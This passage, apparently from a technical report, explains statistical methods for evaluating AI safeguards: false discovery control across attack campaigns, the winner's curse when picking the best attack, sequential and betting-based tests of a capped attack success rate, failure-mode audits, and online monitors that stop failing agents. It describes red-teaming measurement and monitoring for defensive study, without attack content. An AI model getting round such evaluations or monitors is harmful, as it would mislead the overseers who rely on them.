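The Bonferroni correction limits the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of at least one false alarm. An evaluator who screens many systems may care more about the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false (counted as zero when there are no alarms). Grandhi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *False Discovery Rate Control in Ordered Sequential Testing* that a limit on the family-wise rate is also a limit on the false discovery rate. This is because the share of alarms that are false is at most 1, and is zero unless a false alarm occurs.

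The most common way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The evaluator sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*th p-value is at most *iα*/*m*, and rejects the first *i* hypotheses. Suppose four of the ten campaigns produce 7, 6, 6 and 5 successes, and the rest produce 2 or fewer.

| Successes in 20 | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
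|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0024 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.0113 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.0113 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.0432 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

Bonferroni rejects only the campaign with 7 successes. Benjamini–Hochberg also rejects both campaigns with 6, because the p-value in the third row is within its limit and the procedure rejects that row and every row above it.

The evaluator needs all ten p-values before using this procedure, which is awkward if decisions about the early systems can't wait. Grandhi and colleagues deal with tests in a fixed order, where each decision is final. In one of their rules, after *r* rejections so far, the limit for test *i* is

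$$\frac{(r+1)\alpha}{i\alpha + (m-r)(1-\alpha)}.$$

For ten tests at the 0.05 level, the limit starts at 0.0052. If the campaigns come in the table's order, the first rejection raises the limit to 0.0116, just enough to reject the next campaign, and the rule makes the same three rejections as Benjamini–Hochberg. If a campaign with 6 successes had come first, the rule would not have rejected it and would have made only two rejections.

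Grandhi and colleagues prove this rule for independent p-values, but the p-values may not be independent if an evaluator uses what worked on one system to attack the next. Their version that allows any dependence has less power, as their simulations confirm. Bonferroni needs no assumption about dependence, which is a good reason to prefer it for a handful of adaptive campaigns.

The choice also depends on what happens after an alarm. If a single alarm can block a release, the family-wise rate is the natural one to control. If alarms only decide which of many systems get a closer look, a few false ones do little harm. Vaccaro and colleagues worry that the Bonferroni correction can hide real risks, and they want evaluators to use lenient corrections and report both raw and corrected p-values. Reporting both is sensible, but a raw p-value of 0.043 is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also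 reports how many tests they ran.

### Choosing the best attack afterwards

Attackers want to report their best result. Suppose an evaluator tries ten families of attack, 20 times each, and publishes only the most successful one. If every family has a true success rate of 10%, the published one will succeed 4.2 times on average, an apparent success rate of 21%. It will succeed at least 5 times in 36% of such evaluations.

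Searching the log for the worst stretch is even less reliable. In 200 independent trials at the cap, some run of 20 consecutive trials contains 5 or more successes about two thirds of the time. Reporting that run as a 20-trial test therefore raises the false-positive rate from 4.3% to about two thirds.

The theorem still allows adaptive attacks. The evaluator may use the history to choose the next attack, but every trial has to count once it has begun. If the evaluator picks the best family or run at the end, which trials count depends on their outcomes, and lucky trials are more likely to be counted.

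The evaluator can fix this by retesting the best attack, however it was chosen. They announce 20 new trials with a threshold of 5 successes, and only successes in those trials count. The cap holds whatever happened earlier, including the results that led to this choice, so the false-positive rate is at most 4.3% with no correction for the number of families.

Statisticians call the inflated score of a selected winner the *winner's curse*, and two groups measured it in AI benchmarks in 2026. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, then compared ways to report the result. When they reported the best prompt's score on the same questions used to select it, the score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Part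 of this gap arises because the reference value is for a rule that spreads its choice over the shortlisted prompts instead of always using the top one.

The inflation was large enough to change conclusions. For law questions and prompts from a random search, the best-score method agreed with the reference in only 15 of 44 cases on whether tuning had improved the model. The researchers' own method agreed in 42. It repeatedly splits the questions in half, weights the prompts by their scores on one half and evaluates them on the other. In their simulations, the best score also became more inflated as the number of candidates grew, as it would for an attacker with more attacks to choose from.

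In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the inflation on public leaderboards, where the selection is among models. They repeatedly redrew the benchmark's tasks at random, ranked the models again, and measured how far each new winner's score exceeded its original score. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that the top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest correction on a benchmark of just 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those gains were smaller than the estimated inflation.

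In a test that chose winners on half of each benchmark and scored them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73, removing most of the inflation. A bigger benchmark also helps, but halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

Rankings of models by resistance to attack have the same bias in the other direction, because the lowest measured success rate is probably low partly by luck. Schneier on Security quotes attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 2.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer. Luck is a far more plausible explanation for the gap between the two Anthropic models than for the gap between them and Muse Spark.

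Searching for the best attack is still worthwhile. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behavior an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so most evaluations underestimate worst-case risk. This is consistent with the winner's curse. A test usually overestimates the success rate of its best-scoring attack, but an attack that nobody tried may succeed even more often. Fresh trials correct the overestimate for the chosen attack, but only more searching can reduce the underestimate of worst-case risk.

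### How many alarms are false

With an alpha of 0.05, far more than 5% of alarms can be false. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 systems, of which 95 succeed at exactly the cap of 0.1 and 5 succeed at a rate of 0.3. If each system gets 20 trials and 5 or more successes raise an alarm, the evaluator can expect alarms on 3.8 of the 5 violators and 4.1 of the 95 compliant systems. About half of the alarms would be false, even though each compliant system has only a 4.3% chance of raising one.

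| Rule for each system | Violators caught, of 5 | False alarms, of 95 | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 successes in 20 trials | 3.8 | 4.1 | 52% |
| 8 successes in 40 trials | 4.7 | 4.0 | 46% |
| 7 successes in 20 trials | 2.0 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 5 in 20 trials, then 5 in 20 new ones | 2.9 | 0.2 | 6% |

Doubling the trials for every system barely improves the share, because the evaluator uses the extra information to catch more violators and keeps alpha the same. Raising the threshold to 7 removes most false alarms but also misses three of the five violators. Retesting only the systems that raised an alarm, as in the last row, does better on both counts. About eight systems need retesting, which adds about 160 trials to the original 2,000.

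These shares depend on assumptions that the evaluator usually can't check. If the 95 compliant systems had a success rate of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the simplest rule would produce only 0.24 false alarms, and 6% of all alarms would be false. If there were no violators, every alarm would be false.

### What developers and official guidance report

Developers describe their safety tests in *system cards*, documents released with a model. VentureBeat compared two from 2025. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives attack success rates by number of attempts, up to 200, for an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 also reports resistance to jailbreaks, and VentureBeat considers both kinds of measure valid but incomplete. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 breaks the rates down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus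 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the Opus 5 system card for an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios.

Reporting results by number of attempts is better than reporting a single rate, because it shows how much an attacker gains by persisting. But a rate "within 15 attempts" is only the share of campaigns in which at least one attempt succeeded, so a reader can't recover the total number of successes to compare with a binomial threshold. The reader could treat each campaign as one trial, but would then need the number of campaigns as well as the percentage.

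Secondhand accounts can also disagree about what the trials were. VentureBeat says Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5 come from coding environments, while The Decoder attributes them to a benchmark of "very strong" prompt injections. Anyone using the figures to claim a cap on each trial's success rate would have to establish which trials they describe.

Some statistical advice for evaluators predates these cards. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) argues that people who evaluate language models have largely ignored work from other sciences on planning and analyzing experiments. It gives formulas for measuring differences between models and for planning an evaluation, assuming that the questions are a sample from a larger population.

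The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, has since published guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance recommends using power analysis to choose the number of test items, running several trials per item, and reporting standard errors or intervals with the results. It also warns that the number of attempts affects *pass@k* scores, which usually credit a model with an item if any of *k* attempts succeeds.

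The same guidance says evaluators should keep the data for tuning prompts and settings separate from the data for the final result, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. With a 100-item benchmark, this leaves 20 to 30 items for the final test, about the size of the running example, so evaluators with small benchmarks should check the statistical power before using this split. The guidance also describes *preregistration*, agreeing on the method before collecting data, as best practice. This would prevent an evaluator from choosing the best attack or run afterwards. But the document doesn't cover safeguard testing or red-teaming, so it gives no rules for an attacker who learns between attempts.

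*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report on benchmark statistics from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists hidden assumptions and inaccurate estimates of uncertainty among the possible faults of common methods. NIST fitted statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and estimated each question's difficulty. The difficulty estimates account for differences between questions, which make repeated trials on the same question resemble each other, but an attacker who learns creates a different kind of dependence. Official guidance may come next for uplift studies, since NIST opened a draft on them, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), to public comment in November.

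Evaluators who assume independence need to justify it from the way they ran the trials. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, control the family-wise error rate across all pairwise comparisons on a leaderboard. They allow arbitrary dependence within a dialogue but require independence between complete runs of the benchmark. They warn that different random seeds aren't enough to establish this independence, because two runs may still share a cache, the provider's internal state or the grader's randomness, and evaluators can't detect this sharing from the table of scores.

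## Watching results as they arrive and stopping early

The statistics are simple when the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance and looks at the count only once, at the end. But results usually arrive one at a time, and an evaluator who sees four harmful outputs after eight trials will be tempted to stop there to save money. Evaluators also stop because the budget runs out or the provider withdraws the model. Once the results influence when the evaluation ends, the false-positive rate may no longer be 4.3%.

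### Twenty looks at one evaluation

Suppose the evaluator in the running example calculates a binomial p-value after every trial, using all the results so far, and raises the alarm the first time it is 0.05 or less. Each test would be valid if it were the only one. No result is significant after a single trial. After that, the total number of successes required for an alarm is 2 at trials 2 and 3, 3 at trials 4 to 8, 4 at trials 9 to 14, and 5 at trials 15 to 20.

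To find the false-positive rate, take a system whose attempts succeed independently with probability 0.1. Let *a*ₙ(*j*) be the probability that it has had *j* successes in *n* trials and no alarm so far. For every *j* below the threshold at trial *n*,

$$a_n(j) = 0.9\,a_{n-1}(j) + 0.1\,a_{n-1}(j-1).$$

The probability of first reaching the threshold at trial *n* is added to the running total for false alarms. That total is 1.0% after two trials, 2.8% after three, 5.4% after eight and 9.1% after twenty. The evaluator believes the false alarm rate is at most 5%, but after twenty trials it is nearly twice that. No compliant system can have a rate above 9.1% over twenty trials, because extra successes only make this alarm more likely and the coupling proof covers any event with that property.

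The risk of a false rejection grows as the evaluator checks the results of more trials. With many trials, the threshold stays about 1.6 standard deviations above the expected count, but the count for a system at the cap will at some point exceed the expected count by more than any fixed number of standard deviations. As Zhou and colleagues point out, an evaluator who never stops checking is therefore certain to reject a true claim eventually.

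The chance of a false positive approaches 100% much faster if each look uses only new data. Cho and Sun consider a workflow that releases an answer as soon as one step's score looks significant. They show that if every step has at least a 5% chance of a misleading score, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, the chance of a false release within 20 steps is at least 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%.

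### Stopping at the fifth success

The simplest repair is to keep the maximum of 20 trials and the threshold of 5, but stop as soon as the fifth success occurs. Statisticians call this a *curtailed* test. The number of successes never falls, so an evaluation that reaches 5 at trial 12 would still have at least 5 at trial 20. Stopping early therefore raises the alarm in the same cases as waiting, and the false-positive rate stays at 4.3%.

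The power also stays the same, at 76% against a system with an independent 30% chance of yielding on each trial. Against that system, the curtailed test takes an average of 15.4 trials instead of 20. The evaluator can also stop after the sixteenth failure, since at most four of the 20 trials can then be successes and the test needs five.

A fifth success at trial 12 is stronger evidence than one at trial 20, and the evaluator can report a smaller p-value for it. The fifth success comes by trial 12 exactly when the first 12 trials contain at least 5 successes, which has probability at most 0.0043 under the cap. This is a valid p-value if the evaluator decided in advance to stop at the fifth success, but not if they watched the count and picked the moment when the result looked strongest.

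The evaluator can also stop the curtailed test early if the money runs out. If that happens at trial 13 with four successes, the evaluator doesn't reject the null hypothesis. The test loses some power this way, but stopping can't add false alarms.

The curtailed test doesn't allow more trials than the maximum, though. Suppose an evaluator who has fewer than 5 successes after 20 trials always runs another 10 and applies the ordinary 5% threshold for 30 trials, which is 7 successes. The extension raises the false-positive rate by 0.9 percentage points, to 5.2%. That increase is small, but an evaluator who extends the test once will probably do so again, and therefore needs a test with no maximum number of trials.

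### Betting against the cap

An open-ended test can treat the evaluation as a series of bets. The evaluator starts with one unit of play money and, before each trial, bets that the trial will succeed, at odds that would be fair if the success probability were exactly *p*. If the cap holds, the bets are fair at best, so the evaluator cannot expect a profit. A large profit is therefore evidence against the cap.

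Let *M*ₙ be the evaluator's money after *n* trials, with *M*₀ = 1. The money is a *supermartingale* if its expected value after the next trial is never more than its current value, given any history:

$$E[M_n \mid \text{history before trial } n] \le M_{n-1}.$$

If the money also can't go below zero, it is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis whenever the evaluator stops. For such a process, *Ville's inequality* limits the chance that the money ever reaches a high level:

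$$P(M_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha.$$

To prove the 5% limit, suppose the evaluator stops as soon as the money reaches 20, or at some distant final trial if it never does. The expected amount when the evaluator stops is at most 1. If the money reaches 20 in a fraction *f* of evaluations, the expected amount is at least 20*f*, so *f* is at most 1/20. This is true however distant the final trial is, so the limit also holds for an evaluation with no end.

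For a capped trial, the evaluator can use

$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_i (X_i - p)\big), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_i \le 1/p.$$

The number *λ*ᵢ is the size of the bet. The evaluator bets nothing when *λ*ᵢ = 0 and everything when *λ*ᵢ = 1/*p*. With *p* = 0.1, betting everything multiplies the money by ten if the trial succeeds and leaves none if it fails. If the next trial succeeds with probability *q* given the history, the expected value of its factor is 1 + *λ*ᵢ(*q* − *p*). Under the cap, *q* is at most *p*, so this expected value is at most 1 even if the trials are not independent.

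The evaluator must choose *λ*ᵢ before trial *i*, but can base the choice on the results of all earlier trials. An evaluator who chose it after seeing the result could bet everything on every success and nothing on every failure, and would never lose.

### Three successes or six

To test the cap of 0.1 against an alternative of 0.3, the evaluator sets *λ* to 20/9 for every trial. A success then multiplies the money by 3, and a failure multiplies it by 7/9. These factors are also *likelihood ratios*, because a success is 0.3/0.1 = 3 times as likely under the alternative as at the cap, and a failure is 0.7/0.9 = 7/9 times as likely.

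The evaluator rejects the cap when the money reaches 20. Three successes at the start are enough, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. At trial 20 the evaluator needs six successes, which give 21.6, since five give only 5.6. The table compares this rule with the other two.

| Trials so far | Successes needed: new 5% test each time | Successes needed: curtailed test | Successes needed: betting |
|---|---|---|---|
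| 3 | 2 | 5 (not yet possible) | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| False-positive rate by trial 20 | 9.1% | 4.3% | 2.1% |

Betting has a lower false-positive rate over the first 20 trials because it reserves some of its 5% false-positive allowance for later trials. This reduces its power. Against a system that yields 30% of the time, it rejects within 20 trials in 62% of evaluations, compared with 76% for the curtailed test. But it rejects sooner when the system fails badly from the start. By trial 10, it has rejected in 28% of evaluations, compared with 15% for the curtailed test.

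An evaluator with five successes at trial 20 can't yet reject the null hypothesis but can continue testing with 5.6 units, and two more successes in a row would raise that to 50. If trials succeed independently 30% of the time, this test is certain to reject eventually, and takes between 19 and 27 trials on average. The evaluator can also report one divided by the highest amount reached so far as a p-value, which is valid whenever the evaluator stops. If that amount is 5.6, the p-value is 0.18, compared with 0.043 for the fixed test.

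An evaluator who knows the maximum number of trials should use the curtailed test. A betting test makes sense when the length of the evaluation is unknown.

### How much to bet

The bet in the example suits a success rate of 0.3 but can perform badly at other rates. If the true rate is 0.15, the system violates the cap, yet the money almost certainly shrinks over a long evaluation. The expected amount still grows, but only because a few rare evaluations make very large profits. The logarithm of the money, which reflects a typical evaluation, falls by about 0.05 per trial on average. That average change is zero at a success rate of about 0.186. Below that rate, the test is still valid but may never reject.

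A smaller bet solves this. It multiplies the money by 1.5 after a success and by 17/18 after a failure, which are the likelihood ratios for a success rate of 0.15 against 0.1. When the true rate is 0.15, the logarithm of the money grows by 0.0122 per trial on average. The logarithm has to reach 3.0, so a rejection takes about 245 trials or a little more. Choosing the bet that makes the logarithm grow fastest is called the *Kelly criterion*. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses it to set the size of the bets and to choose which question to ask next.

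An evaluator who doesn't know the true success rate can estimate it as the evaluation goes on. If the estimate before a trial is *r*, a success multiplies the money by *r*/*p* and a failure by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*). When the estimate is at or below the cap, the evaluator doesn't bet. A bad estimate loses money but can't make the test invalid. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), an evaluation of how vision-language models read financial charts, uses such an adaptive rule to approximate the Kelly bet from earlier results. The paper accepts "the budget ran out" as a reason to stop.

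The evaluator can also divide the money among several fixed bets. With half on the 0.3 bet and half on the 0.15 bet, the total is the average of two e-processes, which is also an e-process because its expected value is still at most 1. The total is always at least half of what the better bet alone would have earned. For the system with a success rate of 0.15, the delay from splitting the money is at most about 57 trials.

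Splitting the money among bets that start at different trials helps when an attacker needs a while to find an attack. Suppose 40 attempts fail and the attacker then finds an attack that works every time. With the original bet of 20/9, the failures leave the evaluator with 0.00004 units, and it takes 12 successes to reach 20. The evaluator could instead have set aside 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)) of the money to start betting at each trial *j*. The shares are 1/2 for trial 1, 1/6 for trial 2, 1/12 for trial 3 and so on, and they add up to 1. Most of the early money is lost, but the money set to start near the discovery is nearly intact, so eight successes are enough to reach 20.

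Averaging also works across campaigns. If ten campaigns test one claim about one system, the evaluator can start each with one unit of money and reject the claim when the average reaches 20. A single campaign that reaches 200 would be enough on its own. A Bonferroni correction would require the same level from that campaign, but averaging also counts moderate evidence from several campaigns.

When the campaigns run one after another, the evaluator can do better by carrying the money from one into the next, which multiplies the results instead of averaging them. If two campaigns end with 8 and 4 units, their average is 6, but their product is 32, which is enough to reject. The evaluator must choose between averaging and multiplying before seeing the results. Multiplying also requires the cap in the second campaign to hold whatever happened in the first. Averaging is valid however the campaigns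 depend on each other, as long as each final amount has an expected value of at most 1.

### A claim about every sizeable group

Zhou and colleagues use e-processes to audit AI systems for *failure modes*, groups of inputs on which a system performs worse than some required accuracy *q*. Their model's null is that no failure mode exists. Let *μ*(*S*) be the share of all inputs that belong to a group *S*, and *V*(*S*) the system's average accuracy on that group. The claim is

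$$V(S) \ge q \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ with } \mu(S) \ge \epsilon.$$

In their experiments, *ε* is 0.05, so a group has to contain at least 5% of the inputs to count.

Before each trial, the auditor chooses a group by any method, with full knowledge of earlier results, and then draws one input from it at random. Under the null, the group's error rate is at most 1 − *q*. If a wrong answer counts as a success, each trial's success rate is therefore at most 1 − *q*, whatever the auditor has learned, because the input is drawn at random from the group.

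An auditor who picks a single prompt loses this protection. Suppose a test has 448 questions and a system always gets the same 3 wrong and the rest right. Any group with at least 5% of the questions has at least 23, so its error rate is at most 3/23, or 13%, and the system meets a requirement of 85% accuracy. An auditor who draws at random from such a group has at most a 15% chance of seeing an error on each draw. But an auditor who guesses the three hard questions and asks them first sees three errors in a row. If the bet triples the money after each error, 1 unit becomes 27, and the auditor rejects a true claim.

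This null is demanding for a system that always gives the same answer to the same question, because the groups can be any sets of inputs, including sets that nobody would think to name. If the example had four bad questions instead of three, the worst group of 23 would have an error rate of 17%, and a system with more than 99% overall accuracy would violate the claim.

Zhou and colleagues compare four e-processes. All four are products of likelihood ratios, as in the running example, but they differ in how the alternative is chosen and when betting starts.

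| Name | Accuracy assumed in the failing group | When the betting starts |
|---|---|---|
| LR (likelihood ratio) | fixed in advance | first observation |
| LR-UI (with "universal inference") | estimated from earlier results | first observation |
| SR-LR (with the Shiryaev–Roberts method) | fixed in advance | spread over all possible starting times |
| SR-LR-UI | estimated from earlier results | spread over all possible starting times |

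The estimated versions keep a grid of possible accuracies below *q* and give more weight to those that would have earned more money so far. The Shiryaev–Roberts method comes from research on detecting when a process has changed, and it suits an auditor who needs time to learn before finding the failure mode.

### Why an audit can't pass early

The auditor's null hypothesis is that the strategy will have settled on groups with accuracy below *q* by observation *m*, the auditor's budget, and will stay on such groups from then on. If the auditor rejects this hypothesis, the system passes this audit.

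Zhou and colleagues prove that no test that is valid at every stopping time can usefully reject this null before observation *m*. Suppose the auditor has made 30 of 40 observations and every answer was correct. These results would be just as likely if the strategy were going to find a failure mode at observation 40. A test would therefore pass systems with an undiscovered failure mode at this point as often as it passed good ones. Because a valid test can pass the flawed systems with probability at most alpha, its power is also at most alpha, which is no better than passing 5% of systems at random.

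The auditor's e-process therefore starts at observation *m*. Its value increases when the system answers correctly, and rejection again requires a value of 20. Suppose *q* is 0.85 and the auditor bets on an alternative accuracy of 0.95. Each correct answer multiplies the value by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so reaching 20 takes at least 27 correct answers. With a budget of 40, the system can pass at observation 66 at the earliest.

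The auditor can run both tests on the same results without dividing the 5% between them. The two nulls can't both be true, so the auditor can wrongly reject at most one of them. They can't both be true because if no group is below *q*, no strategy can settle on a group below *q*.

The choice of budget reflects a judgment about how hard a system should be to break. Zhou and colleagues suggest a larger budget for high-risk uses, or one based on how many cases a typical user might try. They prove that if the strategy is sure to find any failure mode in the long run, the two nulls become exact opposites as the budget grows, so passing the audit would mean the system has no failure mode. A pass from a real auditor with a budget of 40 does not establish that.

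### Science questions and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues' main simulation used the 448 questions of GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They drew right and wrong answers at random rather than collecting them from a real model, using an accuracy assigned to each combination of subject and education level. The required accuracy was 85%, the auditor could make at most 250 observations, and they ran each setting 100 times.

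The failure mode was in chemistry, where accuracy was 25–40% in the setting with the largest failure, 50–75% in the next and 60–77% in the mildest. Accuracy in the other two subjects stayed at 85% or better. The adaptive auditor did not have the subject labels. It trained small neural networks on the question text to predict where the system would fail, retrained them after every answer, and explored more widely when it found no group that seemed to fail often enough.

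SR-LR-UI had the highest power of the adaptive methods. Spreading the starting times helped when the auditor also estimated the accuracy, but made little difference with a fixed alternative. The adaptive audits found failures much more often than two strategies whose sampling plans were fixed in advance. An auditor who already knew where the failure was could reject after 15 to 25 observations, so most of the observations in an audit are spent finding the failure.

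In the setting without a failure mode, no method reported one. Zero false alarms in 100 replicates is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so this result agrees with the theory. But the test was easy, because every question had an accuracy of at least 85%. The auditor chose questions one at a time, lowest predicted accuracy first, and the cap held only because each question satisfied it separately. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about single prompts on which a system always fails. The better auditors took longer to pass the sound system because they kept choosing the questions it answered least accurately.

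In another version of the simulation, the auditor chose from questions written by a language model. The auditor can't be sure that a group of generated questions represents 5% of real use, or that the questions are typical of the group. Zhou and colleagues advise describing the result as an audit of the generator's output. A failure found this way is real, but it may affect fewer users than *ε* implies.

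The second experiment used a real system, a language model that extracts social information such as housing problems and drug use from hospital notes. Experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, for 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but accuracy ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last drug use. Eleven categories fell below the required accuracy of 83%. Each category makes up 3.6% of the comparisons, which is too small to count alone, but the worst two together make up 7.1% and average 63% accuracy.

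The auditor started with 20 random comparisons, had a budget *m* of 40, and could make up to 400 observations. Over 40 replicates, SR-LR-UI again detected the problem most often and with the fewest comparisons, except for an auditor told in advance which categories were weak. Using only the text, the adaptive auditor sampled less accurate categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. Results were similar when the required accuracy was 85%. Because the system had real failure modes, this experiment measures power, not false positives.

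All the auditors in these experiments were programs. Zhou and colleagues leave human auditors for future work, although people choose the test cases in much of the practice they want to support. Who chooses the groups affects statistical power but not the validity proof.

### Other ways to stop early

Many evaluators want to know a model's average accuracy on a benchmark, which a cap on each trial's success rate can't provide. They can still choose questions adaptively if they select them at random with known probabilities and correct for those probabilities. In *CELEUS* (2026), the evaluator picks informative questions more often and gives each result a weight inversely related to its chance of selection. The method then uses a betting test to check every possible value of the average and reports the values it hasn't rejected. This interval is valid whenever the evaluator stops, and the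 method reached the desired precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated questions than the baselines.

Hsu and Shekhar tried several rules for selecting questions on a similar problem and found that choosing uniformly at random sometimes did better than cleverer rules. If a rule gives some questions a tiny chance of selection, a single answer to one of them can change the estimate greatly, so the evaluator has to keep all bets small to avoid going below zero.

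Separate guarantees for each part of a benchmark also require more observations. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares one pooled interval for the average with separate intervals for each of *J* equally important categories. In a symmetric example, combining the separate intervals makes the overall interval at least √*J* times as wide, so detecting a given difference between two systems takes on the order of *J* times as many observations. Pooling is therefore better when an evaluator needs only the average.

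*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's *optstop* software, which stops testing once a Bayesian estimate of the success rate is precise enough, by default when a 97% interval is narrower than 5 percentage points. In nine test settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have cut the number of trials by 57–97% and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes it attractive for routine benchmarks, but it requires *exchangeable* results, meaning that their order carries no information. An attacker who learns from earlier trials violates this assumption. The method also doesn't guarantee a limit on the false-positive rate, so it can't replace a test of a cap.

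Developers can fix known failures, so they may care more about failures nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session produces a new kind of failure. The evaluator tests whether this chance is low by betting that nothing new will appear. The chance falls as testing uncovers more kinds of failure, so the claim that it is too high usually starts out true and later becomes false. Li and colleagues therefore spread their bets over different starting times, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts method, and over different bet sizes. On records of real coding sessions, their limit was tighter than one based on the Good–Turing estimate of unseen species, even when the Good–Turing limit was calculated without a correction for repeated looks.

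*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the same null hypothesis as the running example to decide when a model has generated enough responses to settle on an answer. The null is that a given answer has probability at most *p*, and the method bets against this null after every response. Here the responses to one prompt are independent draws, so the cap comes from how the model generates them.

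Other methods monitor an AI agent while it works and stop it when it seems likely to fail. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) estimate after each step how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. A false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. If this ratio were known exactly, the threshold of 1/*α* would be valid, and evidence would accumulate on average at least as fast as with any other e-process. In practice, they have to estimate the ratio from labeled runs, so they also offer a threshold calibrated on further labeled runs.

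*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of E-valuator with a simpler monitor that raises an alarm when a single score falls below a calibrated threshold. The simpler monitor was competitive and caught failures earlier, about halfway through a mathematical solution. On solutions from one small model, the version of E-valuator that used the 1/*α* threshold raised more false alarms than the 5% and 10% levels allow. Estimation error is the likely reason, because Ville's inequality applies only to true e-processes. An evaluator with a justified cap doesn't have this problem, because the cap supplies the odds for every bet, so they don't have to be estimated.

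## Unequal caps, graded scores and discarded trials

The tests so far assume that all trials share one cap, have a yes-or-no outcome, and produce a result once begun. In real evaluations, developers may claim stricter caps for some attacks than for others, graders often give a score instead of a verdict, and some requests time out. Some of these changes barely affect the binomial test, while others can raise its false-positive rate several times over.

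### Unequal caps fixed in advance

Suppose the developer claims a cap of 0.05 for ten of the 20 attacks and 0.15 for the other ten. If the evaluator fixes the caps *p*₁, ..., *p*ₙ before the first trial, the ticket proof still works when trial *i*'s ticket is live with probability *p*ᵢ. The number of successes is no more likely to reach any given threshold than the number of live tickets is. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* states its lemma in this general form.

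The number of live tickets has a *Poisson binomial distribution*, which describes independent trials with unequal probabilities. Let *a*ᵢ(*j*) be the probability of *j* live tickets among the first *i*. Then

$$a_i(j) = (1-p_i)\,a_{i-1}(j) + p_i\,a_{i-1}(j-1).$$

For the ten caps of 0.05 and ten of 0.15, this gives a 4.1% chance of 5 or more successes, slightly less than the 4.3% for 20 caps of 0.1.

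An evaluator can often skip this calculation and use the average cap. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that if *p̄* is the average of the caps, then

$$P(X_1 + \dots + X_n \ge k) \le P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\bar p) \ge k) \quad \text{for } k \ge n\bar p + 1.$$

In the example, *n* *p̄* + 1 is 3, so the ordinary binomial tail is safe for thresholds of 3 or more. *Remembering Wassily Hoeffding* (2009) explains the result by noting that, for a given expected count, the count varies most when all the probabilities are equal. More variation makes both high and very low counts more likely, which is why the result needs a condition on the threshold. In an extreme case, two trials always succeed and 18 never do. The average is still 0.1, but the count always reaches 2 and never reaches 3, whereas the binomial count reaches 2 or more 61% of the time.

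Döhler and Roquain (2019), in *Controlling False Discovery Exceedance for Heterogeneous Tests*, use a different binomial that is safe at every threshold. Its success probability is

$$1 - \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\Big)^{1/n},$$

or 0.1014 in the example. With this value, the chance of no successes is the same as with the unequal caps, so no smaller value could be safe at a threshold of 1.

| Threshold | Exact, unequal caps | Binomial, average cap | Binomial, Döhler and Roquain |
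|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.2% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| 2 | 61.2% | 60.8% | 61.6% |
| 3 | 32.27% | 32.31% | 33.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

At the 0.05 level, Hoeffding's condition matters only when a single success raises the alarm. Any higher threshold that violated the condition would be so close to the expected count that a system at the cap would reach it at least a quarter of the time. With a threshold of 1, using the average cap can understate the false-positive rate. If one trial has a cap of 0.051 and the other 19 have caps of 0, the average cap gives a rate of 4.98%, but the true rate is 5.1%.

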